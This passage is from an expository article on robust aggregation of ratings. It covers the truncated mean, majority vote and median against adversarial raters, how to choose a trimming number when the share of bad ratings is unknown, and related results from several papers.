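Guo and Kong prove the other half with a convexity argument that also covers squared loss. For absolute loss a straight line is enough.

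Suppose the answer is yes and h honest raters say so. More yes votes never lower the truncated mean, so the worst the adversaries can do is all vote no, which leaves a total of h. This total is at most n − k, and up to that point the truncated mean never falls below the line (h − k)/(n − 2k). The loss is therefore at most

1 − (h − k)/(n − 2k) = (n − k − h)/(n − 2k)

The right-hand side is linear in h, so its expected value depends only on the average of h, which is (n − k)a. The correlation does not affect this value, and the expected loss is at most (n − k)(1 − a)/(n − 2k).

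Now suppose the answer is no. The adversaries all vote yes, the total is h + k, and the truncated mean is at most h/(n − 2k). The average of h is (n − k)b, so the expected loss is at most (n − k)b/(n − 2k). Weighting the two bounds by μ and 1 − μ gives (n − k)e/(n − 2k). The benchmark's loss cannot be negative, so the regret is at most this number. The other half of the proof gave the same number, which proves the theorem.

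The majority vote fails because it jumps from 0 to 1, and an opponent who controls the correlation can put the honest votes just on the wrong side of the jump. The truncated mean has no jump to exploit because it follows a straight line between its two ends. It is flat only at the ends, where the adversaries could otherwise have pushed the total further.

### The size of the panel and the share of adversaries

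Dividing the top and bottom of (n − k)/(n − 2k) by n gives (1 − γ)/(1 − 2γ), so the regret depends on the share of adversaries, not the panel's size. A company that goes from 100 raters to 1,000 at the same 10% gains nothing in the worst case, because the opponent can scale up the bad pattern. With 1,000 raters, there are 900 or 100 honest yes votes if the answer is yes, and 800 or 0 if it is no.

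This would be absurd if errors were independent. With 90 independent honest raters, each right 80% of the time, and 10 adversaries, the right answer would fail to win a clear majority less than one time in a million. Extra raters are valuable to the extent that they make different mistakes. The theorem doesn't assume that they do, so its guarantee covers panels whose members, for example, share a misleading guideline or consult the same chatbot.

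As γ rises towards its limit, the regret rises towards m. Beyond the limit, the best rule is to ignore the votes and always give the answer that was more likely to begin with. An example with 40 adversaries among 100 raters shows why. Suppose that if the answer is yes, all 60 honest raters vote yes with probability 0.4, and only 40 of them do with probability 0.6. If the answer is no, none of the honest raters votes yes with probability 0.4, and 20 of them do with probability 0.6. The average numbers of honest yes votes are then 48 and 12, as an accuracy of 80% requires. If the answer is no, the adversaries all vote yes, so the total number of yes votes is 60 with probability 0.6 and 40 with probability 0.4. If the answer is yes, they all vote no, except that when only 40 honest raters vote yes, 20 adversaries join them one time in three. The total is then again 60 with probability 0.6 and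 40 with probability 0.4, so it gives no information about the answer, although the honest votes alone would have settled the question. A strong honest majority could still outvote the adversaries, but nobody can tell from the total whether there was one.

### Squared loss

Absolute loss encourages extreme outputs. In the bad case above, the truncated mean returns exactly 0 or 1 and is completely wrong 22.5% of the time. Squared loss penalizes confident errors more heavily, so it suits a company that wants a calibrated probability.

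The best rule under squared loss is again flat at both ends with a straight line between them, but it stops short of 0 and 1. At a total of k or less it returns

μ(1 − γ)(1 − a) / [μ(1 − γ)(1 − a) + (1 − μ)(1 − 2γ − (1 − γ)b)]

and at n − k or more it returns

μ((1 − γ)a − γ) / [μ((1 − γ)a − γ) + (1 − μ)(1 − γ)b]

These are the probabilities that the answer is yes, given a total of k or n − k in the bad case. For the panel of 100 they are 0.225 and 0.775. The regret is 0.225 × 0.775, or about 0.174, compared with 0.225 for the truncated mean and 0.25 for a constant 50%. But this rule requires μ, a and b, while the truncated mean requires only k.

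The theorem's stated range for γ is somewhat too wide. It extends to the smaller of a/(1 + a) and (1 − b)/(2 − b), which is 44% here. But above 37.5%, the formula gives a lower probability of yes as the number of yes votes rises, which violates a condition of the proof. The example with 40 adversaries shows that no rule can then have a regret below 0.25, and always answering 50% gives a regret of exactly 0.25.

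The problem is harder without adversaries. Guo and Kong found no closed formula for that case, because it would require solving a high-degree polynomial equation, and they give an algorithm instead. In their example, the plain mean combines the votes of five honest raters, with a = 0.6, b = 0.4 and μ = 0.5. In one information structure, the number of yes votes is 1 or 5 when the answer is yes and 0 or 4 when it is no, each with probability one half. The mean has a squared loss of 0.32 and the benchmark has none. The opponent can increase the mean's loss to 0.36 by replacing the 4 with a 5 and adjusting the probabilities to keep the average right. But a count of 5 is then ambiguous for the benchmark too, so its loss rises to 0.11 and the regret falls from 0.32 to 0.25. The opponent therefore has to balance raising the mean's loss against raising the benchmark's, and the worst case for the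 mean is a mixture of several information structures.

One adversary removes the trade-off. If a sixth, hostile rater joins the first structure and votes yes when the honest count is 0 or 4 and no when it is 1 or 5, the total is 1 or 5 under both truths. The honest votes still give the benchmark the correct answer. This single structure therefore does maximal harm to the rule and none to the benchmark, and the best response to it can be written down.

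### Decisions and questions with more than two answers

Sometimes a probability is no use, because an answer must be either published or withheld. For this case Guo and Kong turn the truncated mean into a lottery. The rule sets aside k yes votes and k no votes (or all of them, if there are fewer than k) and follows a randomly chosen vote among the rest. They call it the k-ignorance random dictator. If 60 of the 100 raters say yes and k is 10, it answers yes with probability 50/80, or 62.5%. A wrong decision costs 1 under absolute and squared loss alike, so the chance of error equals the absolute loss of the truncated mean, and the rule inherits its optimality and its regret. (The appendix prints a different formula for the regret, which agrees with the main theorem only when μ is one half. The proof, which equates the two rules, supports the version in the main theorem.)

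Randomising is uncomfortable in practice because few companies would want to tell a customer that a lottery decided whether an answer was safe, and because two identical sets of votes may lead to opposite decisions. The lottery only serves to deny the opponent a fixed threshold to aim at. If the correlation is not that adversarial, the majority vote makes fewer mistakes.

The rule extends to m possible answers. In Guo and Kong's example, 10 experts report L, 5 report M and 2 report H, and there are 3 adversaries. Removing three reports of each kind leaves 7 for L, 2 for M and none for H, which had only two. The rule then answers L with probability 7/9 and M with probability 2/9. They state that this is optimal when γ is small enough (below 1/m, among other limits), with a regret of

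(1 − (m − 1)γ − (1 − γ)q) / (1 − mγ)

if every honest rater is right with probability q. For two answers this agrees with the earlier formula, but for three or more it cannot be right. With m = 3, q = 0.8 and γ = 0.1 it gives 0.114, less than the 0.2 that the same formula gives with no adversaries at all. The error lies in assuming that the rule always removes mk reports. In the example it removes only eight of the seventeen, because H runs out.

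The two-answer argument fixes this, at least when all answers are equally likely and equally easy to recognise. Wrong votes do most harm when they all go to the same wrong answer, which reduces the question to a choice between two answers. The rule's regret is then (1 − γ)(1 − q)/(1 − 2γ), or 0.225 in the example, and the opponent can force this regret on any rule by repeating the construction for each pair of answers. The rule is therefore still optimal in this case, but the printed figure should not be used.

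### A test with image classifiers

Because worst cases are rare, Guo and Kong also ran an experiment with image classifiers as the raters. They used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, and asked whether a picture belonged to one class, such as cats. They trained 100 honest models, each on a random 20,000 of the 50,000 training images, and then added varying numbers of adversaries. The adversaries either all voted against the majority of the honest models (the "extreme" strategy) or each voted yes or no with equal probability (the "random" strategy). Guo and Kong estimated μ, a and b from the training images and measured regret against a model trained on the full training set, which stands in for the theory's all-knowing benchmark.

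Their rule for squared loss had the lowest regret against the extreme strategy, with the majority vote close behind. The plain mean did well against a few adversaries but got worse quickly as their number grew. All the rules did better against coin-tossers. When there were few coin-tossers, the plain mean beat the optimal rule, which was too cautious for such harmless adversaries. The truncated mean and the majority vote were nearly equal under absolute loss.

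When the models had to output a decision, the truncated lottery and the majority vote were both correct about 96% of the time, compared with 98% for the model trained on everything. Following one model at random did poorly and got worse with more adversaries. The classes in CIFAR-10 are of equal size, so a model that always output "not a cat" would be correct 90% of the time, only about 6 points less than the truncated lottery and the majority vote.

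The majority vote did almost as well as the truncated mean here, despite ranking far behind it in theory, because the honest models were accurate and rarely failed together. Guo and Kong put the models' accuracy at about 85% in one place and about 90% in another. Usually about 90 of the 100 chose the right label, so even a large group of adversaries could not overturn the vote. The experiment therefore supports trimming over plain averaging but gives little reason to prefer trimming to a majority vote on panels like this one.

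### When raters may report anything

The guarantees require that raters are equally accurate and have only two possible reports. Guo and Kong drop both conditions in an appendix, and the results are much worse. Suppose raters report probabilities, and one of them knows the answer while the others know nothing. The informed rater reports 100% or 0%, and the uninformed ones report 50%. If a single adversary reports the opposite of the informed rater, the panel contains one report of 100%, one of 0% and the rest at 50%, whatever the truth is. No rule can then do better than answering 50%, so the squared regret is 1/4 however many honest raters there are. With m possible answers, m − 1 adversaries are enough, each impersonating an informed rater for a different wrong answer.

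Trimming would in a sense be worse than useless on this panel, because it would discard the only informed report along with the hostile one. This problem doesn't arise in the yes-or-no model, where by assumption no honest rater is better informed than the rest.

Between these extremes, Guo and Kong measure a panel's vulnerability by S, the largest change in the benchmark's answer that changing k reports can cause. If every set of honest reports that can occur has a probability greater than α, the lowest worst-case squared regret lies between αS²/4 and S². The reasoning is that adversaries do the most harm by imitating raters whose opinions carry great weight. These bounds are loose for panels with many possible sets of reports, because α is then tiny and the lower bound is close to zero.

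A milder restriction that works for honest panels does not help against even one adversary. Song, Wang and Kong (2026), in *Robust Aggregation of Quantile Statistics*, study experts who report medians or prediction intervals, and assume that each additional expert's evidence adds no more than it would have added to a smaller group. This rules out the example of the two coins, which reveal the answer only when combined. For medians on a scale from 0 to 1, they prove that the best rule gives a weight of 1/n to the average report and the rest to the midpoint, 0.5, and that this rule beats always answering 0.5 on every finite panel. But the assumption still allows a panel where one expert knows the answer and the others know nothing, so a single adversary would bring the regret back to 1/4.

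## The same question when the number of adversaries is unknown

The best rule for a known number of adversaries discards exactly that many reports at each end. Whoever combines the labels must choose a trimming number k′ without knowing the true number k. The votes on a single question don't help with this choice, though the data can help when there are many numerical scores. Under absolute loss, a moderately wrong k′ increases the loss only slightly, unless the raters are very accurate and k′ is too low.

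### The cost of a wrong trimming number

Guo and Kong's formula for the regret of the truncated mean assumes that k′ equals k. The following derivation, which is not theirs, extends the formula to other values of k′. It starts from the definition of regret and uses the same straight-line argument as the proof for known k.

Suppose first that the rule trims too little, so k′ ≤ k. If the true answer is yes and h honest raters say so, the adversaries do most harm by all voting no, which leaves a total of h. The truncated mean is then at least (h − k′)/(n − 2k′), so the loss is at most

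(n − k′ − h)/(n − 2k′)

The average of h is (n − k)a whatever the correlation, so the expected loss is at most [(n − k)(1 − a) + k − k′]/(n − 2k′). If the true answer is no, the adversaries all vote yes, and the bound is the same with b in place of 1 − a. Weighting the two by μ and 1 − μ gives

regret = [(n − k)e + k − k′] / (n − 2k′), for k′ ≤ k

The term k − k′ is the number of adversaries who survive the trimming. The opponent can reach this figure without any strange correlation. Suppose exactly 72 of the 90 honest raters say yes when the answer is yes, and 18 when it is no. If the 10 adversaries always give the wrong answer, the total is 72 or 28, and the plain mean is off by 0.28 either way. The benchmark only has to distinguish 72 from 18, so it is never wrong.

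Now suppose the rule trims too much, so k′ ≥ k. If the answer is yes, the loss is 1 for every total up to k′, and it is 0 at the highest total the adversaries can leave, n − k. The straight line through these two points never lies below the loss. Its value at the average of h is (n − k)(1 − a)/(n − k − k′). The other answer again gives the same bound with b in place of 1 − a, so

regret = (n − k)e / (n − k − k′), for k′ ≥ k

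To reach this figure, the opponent makes the honest raters cast either n − k or k′ yes votes if the answer is yes, and either 0 or n − k − k′ yes votes if it is no. With n = 100, k = 10 and k′ = 20, they cast 90 or 20 yes votes if the answer is yes, and 0 or 70 if it is no.

Both formulas hold as long as the raters are informative enough for such patterns to have the right averages, which requires k′ to be at most (n − k)a and at most (n − k)(1 − b). In the example, both limits are 72. When 2k′ equals n − k, the second formula can be slightly too high, because two of the opponent's counts are equal and the benchmark can also be wrong. At k′ = k, the two formulas agree with each other and with Guo and Kong's theorem.

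For 100 raters with a single-rater error of 0.2, the worst-case regret is:

| True number of adversaries | k′ = 0 | k′ = 5 | k′ = 10 | k′ = 20 | k′ = 30 | k′ = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.211 | 0.222 | 0.250 | 0.286 | 0.333 |
| 10 | 0.280 | 0.256 | 0.225 | 0.257 | 0.300 | 0.360 |
| 30 | 0.440 | 0.433 | 0.425 | 0.400 | 0.350 | 0.467 |

The top row shows how much trimming raises the regret when every rater is honest. Discarding ten reports at each end raises it by 0.022, less than the 0.055 added by keeping those reports when ten raters are adversarial.

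If k′ stays fixed, the regret from under-trimming grows linearly with the number of adversaries. Each adversary beyond k′ adds (1 − e)/(n − 2k′), which is 0.01 at k′ = 10. The regret from over-trimming grows slowly at first and then faster.

Whether it is worse to discard too few reports or too many depends on the raters. Write R for the regret at k′ = k. Near that point, discarding one report too few at each end adds about (1 − 2R)/(n − 2k) to the regret, and discarding one too many adds about R/(n − 2k). With R = 0.225, discarding one too few adds about 2.4 times as much regret as discarding one too many. The two add the same amount at R = 1/3, and above that discarding too many is worse.

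Two other panels with ten adversaries show how much the value of trimming depends on the honest raters' accuracy. If the honest raters are wrong 1% of the time, the best possible regret is 0.011. The plain mean gives 0.109, almost ten times as much, while trimming with k′ = 20 gives 0.013. If they are wrong 40% of the time, the best possible regret is 0.450. The plain mean is almost as good at 0.460, but k′ = 20 gives 0.514, which is worse than ignoring the raters. Generous trimming therefore makes sense for a company with excellent raters, but a company with poor ones has reason to hesitate before trimming at all.

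### Choosing k′ when only a range is known

Suppose a company believes that between 0 and 30 of its 100 raters are adversarial. Guo and Kong prove that if K is the largest number considered possible and K/n is within the limits of their main theorem, the truncated mean with k′ = K has the lowest worst-case regret over the whole range. This is because an extra adversary can always behave like an honest rater, so having more adversaries never hurts the opponent. It is also consistent with the second formula, which rises with k when k′ is fixed. With k′ = 30, the regret is 0.286 if no raters are adversarial and 0.350 if 30 are.

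This choice protects the company at the pessimistic end of the range but gives it more regret than necessary everywhere else. If all its raters are honest, its regret is 0.286, when 0.200 was possible. Another reasonable aim is to stay close to the best rule for the actual k, whatever that is. In the example, k′ = 20 does this best. Its regret is 0.250 with no adversaries and 0.400 with 30, in each case 0.05 above the best possible, and the gap is smaller in between. Beyond 30 adversaries the gap never rises noticeably above 0.05, and it shrinks to about 0.01 at k = 37, the largest number the theorem covers on this panel. So a company that knows its raters' error rate but has no idea how many are adversarial can set k′ to 20 and keep its regret within about 0.05 of the best possible.

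If the company can attach probabilities to the possible values of k, it can average the columns of the table, weighted by those probabilities. If it gives even odds to 0 and 30 adversaries, every k′ from 0 to 30 has an average worst-case regret between 0.318 and 0.325, so the choice hardly matters. If it is 90% sure that there are none, the plain mean is best, at 0.224, compared with 0.292 for k′ = 30. A cautious company and one that minimizes average regret can therefore choose opposite ends of the range based on the same evidence.

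### Majority vote needs no k at all

The majority vote is the most extreme form of trimming, with k′ = 49 on a panel of 100. It can be used without knowing k or the error rate, and a short argument is enough to bound the accuracy lost by ignoring them.

The argument uses Markov's inequality, which limits how often a quantity that is never negative can far exceed its average. The 90 honest raters cast 18 wrong votes on average. Even with ten adversaries voting against it, the right answer can lose or tie only if the honest raters cast at least 40 wrong votes. That can happen at most 18/40 of the time, because otherwise those occasions alone would push the average above 18. The majority vote therefore fails at most 45% of the time, exactly twice the optimal regret of 0.225.

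In general the honest raters cast (n − k)e wrong votes on average and need n/2 − k to do damage, so the chance of failure is at most

(n − k)e / (n/2 − k) = 2(n − k)e / (n − 2k)

This is twice the regret of the best rule for known k, for any correlation and any k below half the panel. The majority vote's true regret here is 18/41, or 0.439, so the bound is nearly exact. The penalty for not knowing k is a little lower on smaller panels. With eleven raters, two adversaries and e = 0.2, the majority vote has a regret of 0.45 and the best rule for known k has 0.257, a ratio of 1.75.

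The same comparison shows that over-trimming can at most double the regret. Under-trimming can multiply it by ten, as it does for the panel with a 1% error rate. Still, doubling a large regret can leave a company worse off than if it ignored the panel, as happens with 20 adversaries.

### How much depends on correlated errors

The figures above allow the honest raters' errors to be correlated in any way. If the errors are independent, the majority vote fails far less often than in the worst case. Suppose again that 100 raters include k adversaries who always vote against the truth, and that each honest rater is independently right 80% of the time. With 20 adversaries, the majority vote fails on about one question in 6,500, compared with 51.6% of questions in the worst case. With 30, it fails on about 4%, compared with 66.7%. The majority vote breaks down only when the adversaries outnumber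 the honest raters' average margin of correct over incorrect votes, which happens above 37.5% of the panel. With 40 adversaries, it fails on 73% of questions.

The truncated mean does no better when honest raters err independently. With ten adversaries and k′ = 10, the honest raters cast about 72 votes for the right answer, and the rule returns about 0.775 when the answer is yes. Its average loss is 0.225, the same as in the worst case. The output is linear in the number of yes votes, so correlation between raters doesn't change its average. If the output is used as the probability of answering yes, the rule is wrong 22.5% of the time, while a majority vote of the same panel is almost never wrong. A company that needs decisions and trusts its raters to err independently should take a majority vote, even if it knows k exactly.

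Whether it should trust them is less clear. Copying is not in itself a problem by this measure. If all 90 honest raters repeat one person's answer, the majority vote and the benchmark are both wrong 20% of the time, so the regret is zero. The majority vote does badly when some questions are much harder than others. In its worst case with ten adversaries, the honest raters are unanimously right on 56% of the questions and split 49 to 41 in favour of the truth on the other 44%. Their overall accuracy is still 80%, and a majority of them is always right, but the adversaries turn each 49 to 41 split into 49 to 51, so the vote is wrong on every hard question.

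This situation is fairly common, because real questions differ in difficulty. The majority vote fails on a question when the honest raters' margin for the right answer is smaller than the number of adversaries, and it ties when the two are equal. If a company's honest raters usually agree by a wide margin, the majority vote is therefore safe. If they split almost evenly on a large share of its questions, the truncated lottery would be wrong about half as often in the worst case, 22.5% of the time against 44% for the majority vote.

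### Majority voting among noisy but independent raters

Theorists who study how to combine experts' decisions alone often assume that the experts' evidence is independent, because they can't get useful results without that assumption. In *Robust Decision Aggregation with Second-order Information* (2023), Pan, Chen and Kong consider two experts whose evidence may be correlated in any way. They prove that no rule has a lower worst-case regret than following the first expert and ignoring the second, even if the rule randomises or asks each expert to predict what the other will recommend. They then study independent evidence.

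The theorem that Huang and colleagues presented at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, makes the same assumption. As mentioned earlier, it makes the majority vote the best rule for honest raters who answer with enough randomness. A rater who thinks that yes has probability p says yes with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−2λ(2p − 1)))

λ measures how rational the raters are. At λ = 0, they pick either answer with equal probability, and as λ grows, they get closer to always picking the more likely answer. Huang and colleagues prove the theorem for every λ up to a threshold g(n) that depends on the panel's size.

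With one or two raters, λ has no upper limit. For larger panels, the limit falls with every two raters added. A panel of four has the same limit as a panel of three because breaking a tie by a coin toss is equivalent to removing one rater at random.

By Huang and colleagues' formula, the threshold for λ is about 2.64 with three or four raters and 1.74 with five or six. This condition is demanding, since even at λ = 1.74 a rater who is certain of the answer gives the wrong one 3% of the time. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and in their simulations the majority vote can stay optimal somewhat above the threshold. With five highly rational raters, however, a more complicated rule has lower regret than the majority vote.

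A rater might have any of infinitely many kinds of evidence, but Huang and colleagues show that the proof needs to consider only three: evidence that proves the answer is no, evidence that proves it is yes, and one kind in between. They then pair each situation with its mirror image, in which yes and no are swapped. Below the threshold, no rule does better than the majority vote on any pair taken together, so the majority vote is optimal overall.

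In their example of the advisers who say "buy" or "sell", noise can help a team slightly but makes a single adviser worse. Correct advice earns 1 and wrong advice loses 1. A single adviser earns 0.50 on average if perfectly rational and 0.43 if noisy with λ = 2.5. A team of rational advisers still earns 0.50, while a team of noisy ones can reach 0.51 if somebody who knows the pattern of their errors combines their advice.

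Huang and colleagues tested the idea on GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from OpenAI, at three settings of temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are. In one task the model was given the colour of a ball and had to guess which of two boxes it came from, and in the other it answered 500 multiple-choice mathematics questions. Single answers were slightly better at temperature 0, but votes among three or five answers gave better results as the temperature rose. At temperature 0 the model gives nearly the same answer each time, so voting adds almost nothing.

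The experiment supports voting among varied answers, but it is weaker evidence for the theorem. The fitted values of λ in the box task were 13.25 at temperature 0.5 and 8.93 at temperature 1, well above the thresholds. If these are slopes with respect to the probability p, the formula requires dividing them by four, which gives 2.2 at temperature 1, low enough for a panel of three but not five. Repeated answers from one model also share its misconceptions, so their errors are not independent given the true answer. If the model misreads a problem, all five may be wrong.

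Huang and colleagues list correlated evidence, adversaries and raters who differ in rationality as open problems. Their result is therefore a good reason to prefer the majority vote when raters are honest, noisy and independent, but it gives no guarantee when some are adversarial.

### When the raters' accuracy is unknown too

Under absolute loss, a company can apply the truncated mean without knowing the prior probability μ or the accuracy figures a and b. It needs them only to check whether the raters are worth asking. Under squared loss, the best rule depends on these values because they determine how confident the estimate should be.

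Guo and Kong prove two lemmas about the best rule when a and b are unknown. If μ is also unknown, and we know only that honest raters say yes more often when the answer is yes, the best rule ignores the votes and always answers 1/2, with a regret of 1/4. If μ is known, the best rule ignores the votes and always answers μ, with a regret of μ(1 − μ), which is 0.09 when 90% of the true answers are yes. Both results hold even without adversaries.

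The proof relies on raters who are almost useless individually and perfectly informative together. Take 100 honest raters and two possible voting patterns. In the first, the number of yes votes is 0 or 100 when the answer is yes and 1 or 99 when it is no, with the two counts equally likely in each case. The second pattern swaps the two answers. Each rater says yes half the time under both answers, and a tiny change in the probabilities makes a slightly larger than b, as the lemma requires. Someone who knows the pattern can tell the answer from the count without error, but if both patterns seem equally likely, every count is equally consistent with yes and no, so the votes are worthless.

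Few companies know as little as this about their raters, and a minimum level of accuracy is enough to escape the result. Consider the squared-loss rule for 100 raters with ten adversaries, which returns 0.225 for up to 10 yes votes, 0.775 for 90 or more, and a value on the straight line between them otherwise. Suppose the company knows only that a is at least 0.8 and b at most 0.2. Whichever answer is true, the honest raters then cast at most 18 wrong votes on average. The straight-line argument bounds the expected squared loss by

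0.225 × 0.775² + 0.775 × 0.225² = 0.174

This bound holds for every value of μ, and for fewer than ten adversaries too. The company can therefore guarantee a regret of at most 0.174 if it has a minimum for its raters' accuracy and a maximum for the number of adversaries, without knowing μ, a, b or k exactly. If it knew that 90% of the answers were yes, it would do better to ignore the raters and answer 0.9, which gives a regret of 0.09.

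## Scores on a numerical scale with an unknown share of bad ratings

Scores contain more information than yes-or-no votes. With enough raters, a company can use the scores to estimate an item's average almost as well as if it knew how many ratings were bad. But not knowing this number makes it much harder to tell how close the estimate is, so the error bars can be far wider.

The goal is to estimate θ, the average score that honest raters would give, so it no longer matters whether honest raters are right. A share ε of the ratings is bad, as in Huber's contamination model. We first assume that honest scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one point, close to that of the eleven honest scores in the first example.

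### The median needs no guess

The median's error has two parts. Even if all n raters are honest, chance alone typically puts their median about 1.25/√n points away from θ. Bad ratings add a second error, which is largest when they all lie on the same side. If they are all below the honest scores, the middle score of the whole set has a share 1/(2(1 − ε)) of the honest scores above it. On a bell curve, it lies

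b(ε) = Φ⁻¹(1/(2(1 − ε)))

points below θ, where Φ⁻¹(q) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share q of the curve to its left. For small ε this is about 1.25ε:

| Share of bad ratings | 1% | 10% | 20% | 40% | 49% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest shift of the median, in points | 0.013 | 0.14 | 0.32 | 0.97 | 2.06 |

Together the two parts give an error of order 1/√n + ε, and computing the median doesn't require knowing ε. In Luo and Gao's bound, the error is at most 2.57 × (1.36/√n + ε) with a probability of at least 95% when 1/√n and ε are small.

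Even with unlimited ratings, no rule can guarantee an error below b(ε). If two possible bell curves of honest scores have centres 2b(ε) apart, the hostile raters have just enough ratings to make the two cases look identical. Whichever curve is real, they can supply the scores that would be more common under the other. Any estimate is then wrong by at least b(ε) in one of the two cases. *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model* (Chen, Gao and Ren, 2015) proves that a version of the median that also works in many dimensions has an optimal error rate. In one dimension, about √n bad ratings in a set of n, or 100 in 10,000, do no more harm than chance.

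The median gets worse quickly as the bad share approaches one half. If k of n ratings are bad and k is between a fifth and a half of n, the median's error is at most of order √log(en/(n − 2k)) (*Optimal estimation of the null distribution in large-scale inference*, 2024). Even when no ratings are bad, the median needs about 57% more ratings than the mean for the same precision.

### Why a truncated mean needs one

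The median works here because a bell curve is symmetric, so its median equals its average. Many sets of honest scores are not symmetric. Suppose 70% of honest raters give a chatbot's answer a 9, and the 30% who found a mistake in it give it a 2. The average is 6.9 and the median is 9. A truncated mean gives 7.25 if it discards 10% of the scores at each end, 7.83 if it discards 20%, and 9 if it discards 30%. Because trimming more moves the result further from the average, a company with scores like these should trim only as much as it needs to guard against bad ratings.

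Trimming too little is also risky. If 10% of the raters in the earlier bell-curve example, centred on 7, give a 0, the mean is 6.30 with a very large number of raters. Trimming 5% at each end raises it to 6.50, trimming 10% to 6.79 and trimming 20% to 6.84, while the median is 6.86. Most of the improvement comes by the time the share trimmed at each end reaches ε, here 10%. On a scale without limits, if less than ε were trimmed at each end, the remaining bad scores could move the result by any amount.

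*What You See May Not Be What You Get* (2019), a paper on online learning, bounds the truncated mean's error only if the trimming share is at least ε, the share of bad ratings. The bound grows with the trimming share, even if few ratings are bad. In *Robust multivariate mean estimation* (2019), Lugosi and Mendelson set the trimming share according to ε and the desired confidence, and prove that the error is then the best possible for honest scores with a finite variance. According to Diakonikolas and Kane's survey *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2019), a truncated mean has an error of order ε√log(1/ε) if extreme honest scores are as rare as in a normal distribution, but of order √ε if only their variance is known. At ε = 1%, these are about 0.02 and 0.1 points, ignoring constant factors.

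### Choosing from a ladder of guesses

Jain and colleagues found a way to use such estimators without knowing ε. It applies to any estimator that takes a guess g at the corruption level, returns an answer x_g, and has an error of at most f(g) whenever g is at least ε. The function f must be known and must not decrease as g grows. If the guess is too low, the answer may be arbitrarily bad. The method has three steps:

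1. Choose a ladder of guesses, each a fixed factor smaller than the last, starting from the highest level the estimator can survive.
2. Run the estimator once for every guess.
3. Keep the smallest guess g whose answer agrees with those of all larger guesses h, in the sense that |x_g − x_h| ≤ f(g) + f(h).

The agreement test checks whether two answers differ by more than the sum of their guaranteed errors. If they do, at least one guarantee has failed. A guarantee fails only when the guess behind it is below ε, so the smaller of the two guesses must be below ε.

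The error of the result is at most three times the best guaranteed error on the ladder. Let g* be the smallest guess that is at least ε. The answer for g* is within f(g*) of θ, and the answer for any larger guess h is within f(h) of θ, so they differ by at most f(g*) + f(h). So g* passes the test, and the guess ĝ that the method keeps can't be larger than g*. Since ĝ also passed, its answer differs from that of g* by at most f(ĝ) + f(g*), which is at most 2f(g*). The answer for g* is within f(g*) of θ, so the answer for ĝ is within 3f(g*) of θ.

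Take a ladder of three guesses, 5%, 10% and 20%, and use the guess as the trimming share. For bell-shaped scores and a very large number of raters, the guaranteed errors are 0.11, 0.21 and 0.42 points. The honest scores again centre on 7, and the hostile raters all report 0:

| True share of bad ratings | Answer for 5% | Answer for 10% | Answer for 20% | Guess kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5.72 | 5.92 | 6.58 | 20% |
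| 10% | 6.50 | 6.79 | 6.84 | 5% |

When 20% of the ratings are bad, the answers for guesses of 10% and 20% differ by 0.66, slightly more than the permitted 0.64, so the method rejects 10%. It also rejects 5%, whose answer is even further off. That leaves the guess of 20%, whose answer has an error of 0.42.

With 10% bad ratings, the method keeps a guess of 5%, which is too low, because the answers for 5% and 10% differ by 0.29 and the test allows a difference of up to 0.33. The result is 6.50, an error of 0.50, whereas a guess of 10% would have given an error of 0.21. This is within the factor of 3, but not by much. The median would have had a smaller error in both rows. The ladder is useful for estimators that need a guess, but bell-shaped scores on a single scale can be combined without one.

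A second version of the method reduces the factor to 2. It draws an interval of x_g ± f(g) around every answer, finds the smallest guess for which that guess's interval and those of all larger guesses share a point, and returns any such point. In the lower row of the table, the three intervals overlap between 6.57 and 6.61, so the error is at most 0.43. Finding a shared point is easy on a number line but can be slow when each answer consists of many numbers. The version with the factor of 3 avoids this search because it only compares answers in pairs.

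No method that uses only the answers and their guaranteed errors can guarantee a factor below 2. Jain and colleagues prove this with two guesses, a tiny δ and 1, where the guaranteed error f(g) equals the guess g. The answer for δ is 1 + δ and the answer for 1 is 0. If the truth is 1, both guarantees hold, so a method with factor c must return a result within cδ of 1. If the truth is −1, only the guarantee for the larger guess holds, so the result must be within c of −1. The method has the same inputs in both cases, so the same result must meet both conditions. Since 1 and −1 are 2 apart, c + cδ must be at least 2, so c is at least 2/(1 + δ), which approaches 2 as δ shrinks.

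The true ε will usually fall between two guesses, so spacing the guesses more closely gives a slightly better result. If each guess is 1.1 times the next, the error is at most 3f(1.1ε), though the smallest guess limits how low this bound can go. Going from 49% to 0.1% takes 66 runs at that ratio, or ten if the guesses halve each time. Not knowing ε then increases the error bound by a constant factor, as it did for the majority vote on a yes-or-no question.

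Lepski published this idea in 1991 for a different statistical problem. Depersin and Lecué (2019), in *Robust subgaussian estimation of a mean vector in nearly linear time*, used a similar comparison of answers when the number of outliers was unknown. Dalalyan and Minasyan (2020), in *All-In-One Robust Estimator of the Gaussian Mean*, ran one estimator over a sequence of corruption levels, also losing a factor of 3. Jain and colleagues added one short argument that covers every estimator of this kind.

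The guarantee depends on how tight f is. *Adversarially Robust Topological Inference* (2022) warns that in practice the method's success depends on tight error bounds and on knowing the other parameters in them. If f is too loose, the test accepts bad guesses, as it did in the lower row of the table.

A single high guess at the share of bad ratings may be enough. Anderson and Phillips (2025), in *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study*, compared many estimators, mostly on sets of 500 data points with 500 coordinates each. The accuracy of the best estimators, which search for suspicious patterns across all coordinates, depended little on the assumed corruption level as long as it was not below the true one. But a mean trimmed separately in each coordinate got much worse on clean data as the assumed level rose towards 45%.

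### When the spread of honest scores is unknown too

If the only assumption about the honest scores is a limit on their variance, the error bound is of order σ√ε, where σ is their standard deviation and ε is the share of bad ratings. A good upper limit on either ε or σ is enough. A company that knows ε can trim that share of the scores at each end. If it knows σ instead, it can keep removing the score farthest from the average until the remaining scores are about as spread out as honest ones should be.

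Jain and colleagues show that no method can achieve this error if ε and σ are both unknown. In a ratings version of their example, 90% of raters give an answer a 5 and 10% give it a 10. If everyone is honest, then ε = 0 and θ = 5.5. If every honest rater gives a 5 and the 10s come from hostile raters, then σ = 0 and θ = 5. The target error σ√ε is zero in both cases, so a method would have to return exactly 5.5 and exactly 5 for the same data. Any answer is wrong by at least a quarter of a point in one of the cases, however many ratings are collected.

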